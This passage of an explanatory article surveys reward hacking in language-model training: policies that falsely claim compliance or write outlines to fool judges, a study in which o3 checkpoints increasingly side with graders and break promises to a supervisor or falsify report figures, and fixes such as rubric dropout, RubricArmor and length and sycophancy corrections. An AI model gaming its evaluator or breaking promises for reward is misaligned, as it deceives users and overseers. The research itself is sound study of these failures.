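A separate evaluation avoided that problem by having another judge, GPT-4o mini, strictly grade every answer to a set of held-out questions. Distillation still scored higher on the science questions, but by much less, with 0.735 against 0.682 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 against 0.815 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The judge and the answers were different, so these scores are not directly comparable with the regraded ones, but they suggest that the choice of preparation affects overall quality less than the fall from 0.830 to 0.404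 implies.

The false claims also weakened the training signal. In 41.2% of the groups from the imitation-trained policy, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks. In those groups, an answer with a real derivation scored no higher than one that merely claimed to have one.

Wang and colleagues think the claims may have started with the teacher. They had told it to maximise the rubric score, so it may have stated in some answers that they were complete or correct. If the policy picked up this habit through imitation, reinforcement learning could then strengthen it. Distillation never trained the policy to reproduce the teacher's whole answers, which may have kept the habit rare.

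In another run, the team asked the teacher to write a complete answer, with no mention of maximising the score. The policy then learned to exploit the judge in a different way, by writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. When a question asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it wrote instructions such as to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effect on performance. The judge gave this outline full marks too, crediting it for content that was not there. After 896 steps, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

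### Acting on beliefs about the grader

All these cases could arise because training reinforces habits that score well. A model may also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. The team comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

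Habit and reward-seeking can produce identical answers as long as the grader rewards the same thing, but the answers differ when the model's beliefs about the grader change. For example, a model that compliments users out of habit would continue after learning that graders now dislike compliments, whereas a reward-seeking model would stop.

To change a model's beliefs, the team fine-tuned it on thousands of invented documents, including articles, memos and transcripts, that described what various authorities prefer. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

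Each measurement used two copies of a model. For one copy, the documents might say that OpenAI's code grader prefers double quotation marks in Python code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Both kinds of quotation mark work identically in Python, so the choice affects only wording. The documents had to contrast the grader's preference with another authority's because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users or developers shared it.

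The team then measured how often each copy used double quotation marks. The difference between the two rates, usually converted to log-odds, shows how closely the model follows the grader's preference. The other style tests compared two ways of building lists and two ways of handling errors.

To test the method, the team trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurements mostly matched the training, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The team attributes this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

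They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 model only to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

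Another test measured honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
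|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later checkpoint behaved more honestly than the earlier one when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so testing only under that condition would have made the later checkpoint look like an improvement. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

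Training a model to exploit its tests had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that an outside group had trained in this way. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from another developer, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

Some models also mention graders in their written reasoning. On evaluations the team designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. They took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so someone reading only the written reasoning would miss some of the behaviour.

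These experiments concern coding models and automatic code graders, not judges of conversation. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and the checkpoints had not had the safety training a released model would normally receive. A model trained on a judge's opinion of its tone might not become as reward-seeking.

If training on such verdicts taught a model to seek reward, correcting the evaluator would be less effective than it appears. A model that had only learned a habit of flattery would gradually lose it under an evaluator that penalizes flattery. But a reward-seeking model could stop flattering wherever it expects that evaluator and resume wherever it expects a different one.

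## Do written rubrics keep the evaluator on substance?

A written rubric keeps an evaluator on the substance its criteria name, but does little to prevent faults the criteria leave out. In the most detailed experiment so far, training on rubrics made medical answers more complete but nearly three times as long, and AI judges grading without the rubric rated them less accurate. Stronger judges and better criteria reduce these problems but don't eliminate them.

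### How a rubric becomes a score

The principles in Anthropic's constitution are written before anyone has seen a prompt and apply to every prompt, whereas a rubric usually lists what matters for one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the two as the same kind of object at different levels of detail.

Some criteria describe things the answer should contain, and others describe things it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the judge's yes-or-no verdicts like this:

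$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{weight of wanted features present} + \text{weight of unwanted features absent}}{\text{total weight}}$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1. A small rubric for the basil question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names overwatering as a likely cause | 5 |
| Explains how to tell when the plant needs water | 3 |
| Suggests asking a garden centre if the plant does not recover | 2 |

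The plain answer, which gives overwatering as the cause and recommends feeling the soil, meets the first two criteria and scores 0.8. Suppose a second answer gives the same advice, mentions the garden centre, and recommends spraying the leaves with vinegar, which would damage them. It would score 1.0. The garden-centre line earns two points even though it could end almost any gardening answer, and the vinegar advice loses none because no criterion covers it. If both answers were in the same GRPO group, training would make the one with the vinegar more likely.

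A fourth criterion, with a weight of 5, could penalise an answer that "recommends something that would harm the plant". The plain answer would then score 13 out of 15, or 0.87, and the vinegar answer 10 out of 15, or 0.67. This only works if the judge knows that vinegar harms leaves. A criterion that mentions vinegar would not require that knowledge, but it would miss every other harmful remedy.

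### The case for rubrics

When a judge gives one overall score, nobody can tell how much of it came from content and how much from tone. A rubric scores the two separately, so developers can see which criteria an answer met. They can also decide in advance how much style should count.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the rubric from a question and a reference answer. The model is instructed to sort criteria into four categories: essential facts and safety checks, important reasoning, optional style or extra depth, and pitfalls. Style ranks below facts and reasoning. Under the instructions, leaving out an essential fact invalidates an answer, but a weighted sum does not enforce this by itself. With the basil rubric, an answer that never mentions overwatering can still get half the points.

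Training on rubrics can produce real gains, at least as measured by other rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions using a strong judge. Its score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, rose from 0.214 to 0.316. A different judge, GPT-4.1, graded the benchmark, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of its training judge. But HealthBench also grades answers against lists of criteria, so it can share the weaknesses of the training rubrics.

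### When the judge credits content that is missing

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, wanted to distinguish failures where a judge misapplies a good rubric from failures where it correctly applies a poor one. To study the first kind, they trained copies of the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. They used about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric.

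Three reference judges that took no part in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the team calculated what they call the exploitation rate, the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected. If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the reference judges unanimously reject four, the rate is 40%.

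| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reference judges before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21% | 19–28% |
| Growth in answer length | 4.1 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the points that the weak judge newly credited were for content that no reference judge could find. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points, so the problem was not limited to a small model.

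Requiring unanimous rejection makes the rate a cautious estimate. But the rate could rise even if the judge's behaviour didn't change. As a policy runs out of easy improvements, genuine new credits become rarer, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the total. Other measurements show that the policy did eventually get worse. In medicine, the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain, while the weak judge's own score kept rising. With the strong judge, the policy kept nearly all of its HealthBench gain.

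The strong judge's figures are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well all the judges agreed with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge scored 80.2 in medicine, within the reference judges' range of 79.7 to 80.9. When it disagrees with the reference judges, they may be wrong, and some of its 15% to 28% may reflect criteria on which careful graders differ. GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The two judges therefore differed by only four to six points on existing answers, but by much more once a policy had trained against them.

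#### How the judges went wrong

The team had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 wrong credits, and then sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. A judge might credit "advises checking the soil and the drainage holes" when the answer mentions only the soil.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. An answer that says "water less often" might get credit for naming overwatering as the cause.
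- In 29.4%, the judge accepted something on the right topic but not specific enough. "Feed the plant" might pass for a diagnosis of nitrogen deficiency.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both judges' errors were split among the categories in nearly the same proportions. None of the categories concerns flattery or tone. The rubric listed specific content to look for, and the judges still gave answers the benefit of the doubt. The false claims of compliance that Wang and colleagues found are an extreme case, because those answers mention the required content without supplying any of it.

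#### A warning sign in the policy's probabilities

Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of trouble that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy found each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

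If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much the same way with or without the rubric.

Under the weak judge, the gap narrowed until the middle of training, then stalled or widened again at about the point where the reference judges' scores peaked. Across the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the reference scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. The weak judge's score did not show this peak, since it was highest at or near the end of training. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

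In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak judge never raised its score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could evidently produce most of the required content, but could not predict which points a particular rubric would count.

A narrowing gap shows only that the policy is moving towards the rubric, not that the rubric includes everything important.

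### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a strong judge was enough by comparing the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge to the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three reference judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without seeing the rubric:

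| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues blame how the rubrics are weighted. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria, and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should contain, but they would find it almost impossible to anticipate every way an answer can mislead or go off topic.

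The policy's progress followed the same pattern. By weight, it met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Such advice can be useful in medicine, but the judges' rating for safety fell slightly. At least some of the added disclaimers were probably like the garden-centre line in the basil answer.

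This account rests on correlations. Answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 over training, and longer answers to the same question tended to meet more inclusion criteria and contain more incorrect claims. But the *share* of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with meeting those criteria, so the policy may have made more errors because it was making more claims. As a next step, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest training another policy on a more balanced rubric, which would test the explanation directly.

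The preference for the untrained model also depends on how the judges were instructed. They had to rate conciseness, among other qualities. The scale for factual correctness was based on the number of false claims, so a longer answer would get a lower rating than a short one with the same error rate. The judges also had to mark down long lists containing several errors. Counting errors is reasonable when a patient might act on any of them, but a different prompt could have produced a smaller preference. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 already penalise padding. No doctors or patients compared the two sets of answers.

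Even so, training with the strong judge instead of the weak one more than halved the decline in the overall rating given without the rubric. In medicine, that rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The remaining decline is consistent with a rubric that has too many requirements and too few prohibitions.

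### Adding penalties

The obvious fix is to add criteria for what an answer should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues cite He and colleagues, who found that models trained on rubrics wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. He and colleagues then added a fixed set of criteria that penalise known tricks.

Ingratiating wording is relatively easy to penalise. A criterion for the basil question could deduct points from an answer that "opens by complimenting the user or the question". The judge could apply it without knowing anything about plants, and only the warm answer would lose points. But each such rule covers only the habit it describes, so the policy could still put the compliment at the end or replace it with reassurance. In counselling, a broader rule against warmth would also penalise part of the substance.

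Rules about truth cover more but are harder to apply. To check that an answer "contains no incorrect statements", the judge has to assess every claim in it. The criterion is also all or nothing, so the policy gets no extra reward for reducing ten errors to one.

Penalties cannot replace rewards for content either, because a blank answer avoids every mistake. It would score 5 out of 15 on the basil rubric with the vinegar criterion added. If most of the points were for avoiding mistakes, a cautious answer with almost no content could beat a useful one with a single flaw. A fixed list of penalties can also miss new habits that the policy develops, so some teams write penalties during training.

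### Changing which criteria count

Many rubrics repeat the same generic criteria, such as "well-organised", across thousands of prompts. A policy that learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary can meet that criterion every time, whatever the summary contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that meeting a particular criterion is never certain to earn a reward.

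Within a given step, all answers to a prompt get the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The selection of criteria changes the next time the prompt comes up. The reduced rubric always has at least three criteria, and evaluation uses the full rubric.

Leaving out criteria at random might discourage tricks because broad improvements then produce a steadier training signal than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Suppose two answers each score six points above their group's average. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second leads by one point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads fall to three points on average. But the first answer's lead is either six or zero, a standard deviation of 3, while the second answer's lead has a standard deviation of only about 1.2. The team presents this explanation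 as an intuition and has not established that it accounts for the results.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and checked them every 20 steps on two other benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, served as the reference judge. The table gives its scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

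| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Without dropout, the policy's answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and those to the science questions all reached the maximum length. Dropout reduced this decline. The gains were largest on criteria that required comparisons, limitations and other demanding content, which suggests that the answers kept more of their substance.

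On ResearchQA, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. To do this, a developer needs a way to recognise the peak, such as an occasional check by a reference judge or the gap in the policy's own probabilities. Each condition had only one training run. Leaving out half the criteria did not improve the smallest model's score on the medical benchmark.

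Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward tidy formatting, and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Grouping criteria with similar wording and leaving out whole groups together raises this to 50%. This change improved the reference scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

However, leaving out some of a rubric's criteria cannot make up for a missing one, so if no criterion penalises the vinegar, no selection of them will. The reference judge also graded against rubrics, so the results do not show whether readers would have preferred the answers overall.

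### Attacking the rubric before training

Another approach is to look for missing criteria before the policy can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks. The paper's method, RubricArmor, searches for answers like this.

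In each round, an attacking model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If the judge gives the answer full marks, another model checks whether the defect is real and whether it makes the answer substantially worse. If both are true, a repair model revises the rubric. The team accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

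The repair model must also limit each criterion to one requirement and include the facts needed to judge it. Both rules address errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found. A single requirement can't be half met, and stating the exact fact leaves the evaluator less room to accept a vague match.

The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the question gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and RubricArmor reached 77.1%. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an answer that contained them. Concrete examples seem to matter because a repair based on an imagined defect can penalise good answers. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4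 to 4.7, so the gain there came mainly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

The rubrics also helped in training. The team trained three small models on 2,000 user requests. The table shows their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Rubrics used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
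| Written directly | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| Best competing method | 22.8% | 32.4% | 42.2% |
| RubricArmor | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, a competing method had a slightly higher raw win rate than RubricArmor but fell behind once the benchmark corrected for length, which suggests that its advantage came partly from longer answers. The differences are small for Qwen3-4B, which started out as the strongest of the three models.

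This is only indirect evidence against reward hacking, because the team did not report how often its trained policies earned credit for missing content. The attack also happens before training, so it may miss exploits that a policy later discovers. In the main experiments, a single small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as attacker, checker and repairer. If it wrongly treated vinegar as good for basil, it would neither attack the rubric on that point nor recognise the defect. The team acknowledges that mistakes in checking defects can end up in the revised rubric.

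### Leaving some criteria to a program

A program can check some criteria without a judge's opinion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Huawei for questions about images, such as reading a value from a chart or solving a geometry problem. If a criterion has a definite target, a language model only extracts the relevant value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. A judge evaluates the remaining criteria.

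Each step gets only the information it needs. The extracting model is not given the target, because it might copy that instead of extracting the answer's content. Neither model is given the image, because a model with the image might solve the problem itself and credit the answer with that solution. Zhao and colleagues suspected a similar mistake in judges that accepted answers with no content.

The method also gives no reward to an answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, however well it does on the rest. Under this rule, an answer about the basil that never mentioned overwatering would get no reward, instead of half the points for its other advice.

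The team trained a vision-language model with 30 billion parameters on three collections of questions. They compared their method with ordinary training in which a program checks only the final answer. The starting model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks. Training on final answers alone raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the collection, and the new method raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. The team changed several things at once, so these scores do not show how much the program-checked criteria contributed.

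A separate audit isolates that contribution better by measuring how often the evaluator wrongly gave credit to 1,000 deliberately bad answers, with and without the program.

| Kind of bad answer | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without a final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to deceive the evaluator | 18.0% | 21.2% |

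On ordinary answers, the evaluator was about 95% accurate either way, so a test on those alone would have missed the benefit. Deceptive answers still got undeserved credit almost a fifth of the time, and more often on the program-checked criteria (21.4%) than on those left to the judge (13.7%). The program's comparison may be exact, but a language model still has to extract the value first, and an answer can mislead it at that stage.

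The method works best when someone already knows the correct value. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the evaluator's training data, but that data came from questions about mathematics, charts and visual puzzles. Open-ended advice has fewer correct values to check against. A program could count the words in an answer about basil or compare its first sentence with a list of stock compliments, but it could not determine from the text alone that vinegar would damage the leaves.

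## Can the score be corrected for style?

Developers can correct a score for a stylistic feature that they have identified and can measure. Such corrections have reduced the advantage of long answers and, in small tests, made trained policies less wordy and less sycophantic. They do little against stylistic habits that nobody has identified yet. A 2026 method that looks for such habits during training produced better counselling replies and stories than training with an uncorrected reward model did, but it could penalise a habit only after the policy had begun to adopt it.

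### Predicting the result at equal length

The simplest correction leaves the evaluator alone and adjusts its verdicts afterwards. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each model's answers with a baseline's, models could raise their scores just by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

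$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma\right)$$

Here θ is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline. Δ is how much longer its answer is, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The tanh function levels off at 1, so making a very long answer even longer has little effect.

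Suppose a model has a θ of −0.4 and a φ of 0.8, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the sum without the instruction term is 0.21, and the model has a 55% chance of winning. Correcting for length means setting the length term to zero, which leaves −0.4, or a 40% chance, so the model's apparent lead came entirely from length.

The team tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to answer in as much detail as possible. The table shows how GPT-4 Turbo did against its own ordinary answers.

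| Instruction | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Answer in detail | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Open models trained on preferences lost the most places on the full leaderboard. One of them fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus, which wrote about half as much, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of the same models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a gain of that size could be chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters also like long answers, so agreement with them is only partial evidence of a better measure.

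A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted many wins at equal length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient φ reduced this to 12.2%.

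Other rankings have since extended the method to more features. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, added length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the regression behind its ranking, which is based on human votes. The site, now called Arena, later added emojis and a five-step scale of sentiment. Scale AI corrects its own ranking for length, formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). Llama 4 dropped from second to fifth place on Chatbot Arena with the style correction on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

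None of these regressions proves that a feature caused the votes. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) warn in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that a positive tone may be more common in better answers.

### Taking the length bonus out of a reward

AlpacaEval's formula doesn't carry over directly to training, because it depends on which model wrote each answer and which instruction it was answering. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method, subtracting the average reward of answers of similar length from each answer's reward.

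Suppose a reward model gives a short answer about basil 5.0 and a long one 6.0. If short answers average 4.2 and long ones 5.6, subtracting those averages gives corrected rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, so the short answer now scores higher. In practice, the team estimates the averages with a regression that gives more weight to answers closer in length. Correcting 300,000 rewards takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

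They tested the corrected rewards by training two small models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions. A reward model picked the best and worst of the five, and the model that wrote them learned from these pairs through DPO. With one of the two reward models, Llama's answers averaged 1,967 characters before training, 2,404 after training on the original rewards, and 1,867 after training on the corrected ones. Its length-controlled win rate was 51.4% with the correction and 41.8% without it.

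That win rate is corrected for length, so it favors a policy trained on length-corrected rewards. Eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following provide a more independent check. Llama's average score on these benchmarks fell from 62.7 to 60.5 after training on the original rewards, but only to 61.9 after training on the corrected ones.

Subtracting a flat 0.001 points per character did nearly as well in that experiment, with a win rate of 50.0% and a benchmark average of 61.8. But reward models use different scales, and the same penalty barely affected one of them while making others favor short answers. Judges from 2026 already give padded answers lower scores, so a flat penalty would add to their error. A correction fitted to the judge's own scores could instead raise the scores of longer answers.

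Huang and colleagues' method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If the longer basil answers are mostly those that explain how to check the soil, the correction takes away credit they earned. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length affects AI judges' verdicts through the amount of information in an answer, and more information is often a good reason to prefer an answer. For such cases, Huang and colleagues add a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bonus, but the developer has to decide how much of the bonus was deserved.

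### Retraining the evaluator

A developer who controls the evaluator can try to remove the preference itself by training on pairs that differ only in style. For example, if two answers give the same advice about drainage but one opens with a compliment, a soft label of 50% trains a reward model to score them alike. The developer can also add the compliment to a worse answer and label that answer as the loser. But if compliments appeared only on losing answers, the reward model could learn to penalize them, so some winning answers need compliments too.

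Another approach is to give the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. ODIN, a method from 2024, trains the model to keep length out of the quality output, so that a policy can learn from that output alone. This is practical for length because a program can count characters, but it would be much harder for vagueness, which can't be measured by a simple count.

A third approach combines several reward models into an ensemble. Suppose each model's score is the answer's quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging four models' scores halves that standard deviation to 0.3. But if all four models also add half a point for a compliment, the average still includes the full half point. This bonus is smaller than a single model's typical error but larger than the ensemble's, so the ensemble rewards compliments more consistently than any single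 model does.

Using the lowest of the four scores instead of the average protects against faults that only some of the models have. If one model scores the basil answer with the vinegar at 8 and the others score it at 4, the reward is 4. But the lowest score still includes any bonus that all the models give. Reward models trained on the same preference labels are likely to share such bonuses, as the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested did. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper that found, in the words of its title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

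### Editing the last layer

BiasReducer, the method Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, corrects a finished reward model by changing only its last layer. That layer multiplies each number in the model's internal representation of an answer by a weight and adds up the results.

To locate a feature such as length in the representation, the team trained a small extra network on pairs of answers. It learned from natural differences, such as word counts, and from answers rewritten to be longer or shorter. The other features were verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis. For each feature, the team calculated the direction *C* in which the representation tends to move as the feature increases. They then removed some of the part of the weights *w* that lies along it:

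$$w' = w - \lambda \, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C} \, C$$

Suppose the representation had only two numbers, one for sound advice and one for length, with weights of 2 and 1. If *C* were (0, 1), a full correction (λ = 1) would leave weights of 2 and 0. But longer answers often contain more advice, so *C* might be (0.6, 0.8). A full correction would then give weights of 0.8 and −0.6, which removes most of the credit for sound advice and penalises length. A half correction (λ = 0.5) would give weights of 1.4 and 0.2.

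Liu and colleagues therefore choose λ separately for each feature, taking the value that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set limit. For a new collection of answers, the method ranks the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then combines up to four edits, which it chooses without new preference labels.

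The team compared BiasReducer with two retraining methods. One fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of ordinary pairs and answers rewritten to change their style. The other used RRM, an earlier procedure for training more robust reward models. The table shows how often five reward models, on average, picked the better answer in three tests where style can mislead.

| Correction | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
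|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten answers | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| RRM | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, 18 points on Arena-StyleConflict, only raises the reward models' accuracy to chance. In every pair in that test, people had rejected the answer with the favoured style. A reward model that preferred plain answers just as crudely would score very well, so the test cannot detect overcorrection. The limit on lost accuracy partly guards against it.

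Training a policy is a better test. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two small models with the original and edited versions of one of the reward models, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the results. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 words to 331 under the original rewards, but only to 285 under the edited ones. Its quality rating was 4.53 out of 10 with the edit and 4.29 without it. For Llama-3.2-3B, quality was the same either way, but the sycophancy score was 0.03 with the edit and 0.11 without it.

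These results come from a favourable case, because the edit had improved this reward model more than the other four on two of the three tests. The quality ratings also depend on a single AI judge. Still, the edit made both policies less wordy and less sycophantic without lowering their rated quality.

### Writing penalties during training

Most of these corrections require the developer to list the features before training starts. Dynalize, which Baldo and colleagues introduced in October 2026, builds the list during training. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 of the policy's recent answers, along with their reward-model scores and whether each scored above or below its group's average. It looks for faults in the higher-scoring answers, since training reinforces those, and can add one penalty to the list at a time.

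A penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts and must be specific enough to check in a single answer. A second pass rejects it if an existing penalty already covers the same behaviour. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new answer against the whole list:

$$\text{reward} = \text{reward-model score} - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties triggered}$$

Dynalize drops a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it. GLM 5.2 runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

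Whether a habit still raises the total reward depends on the penalty's weight, here 0.5. If opening with "Okay" adds 0.3 to the reward model's score, the penalty turns that into a net loss of 0.2, but if it adds 0.8, a net gain of 0.3 remains. Once all 16 answers in a group open with "Okay", the penalty no longer affects their advantages, so it has to be applied while some of the answers still avoid the habit.

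Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on counselling and short-story writing. The reward model for counselling was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the one for stories was trained on the preferences of readers. The experiments therefore show that human labels do not prevent reward hacking, but they do not test how well Dynalize would correct an evaluator trained on AI labels.

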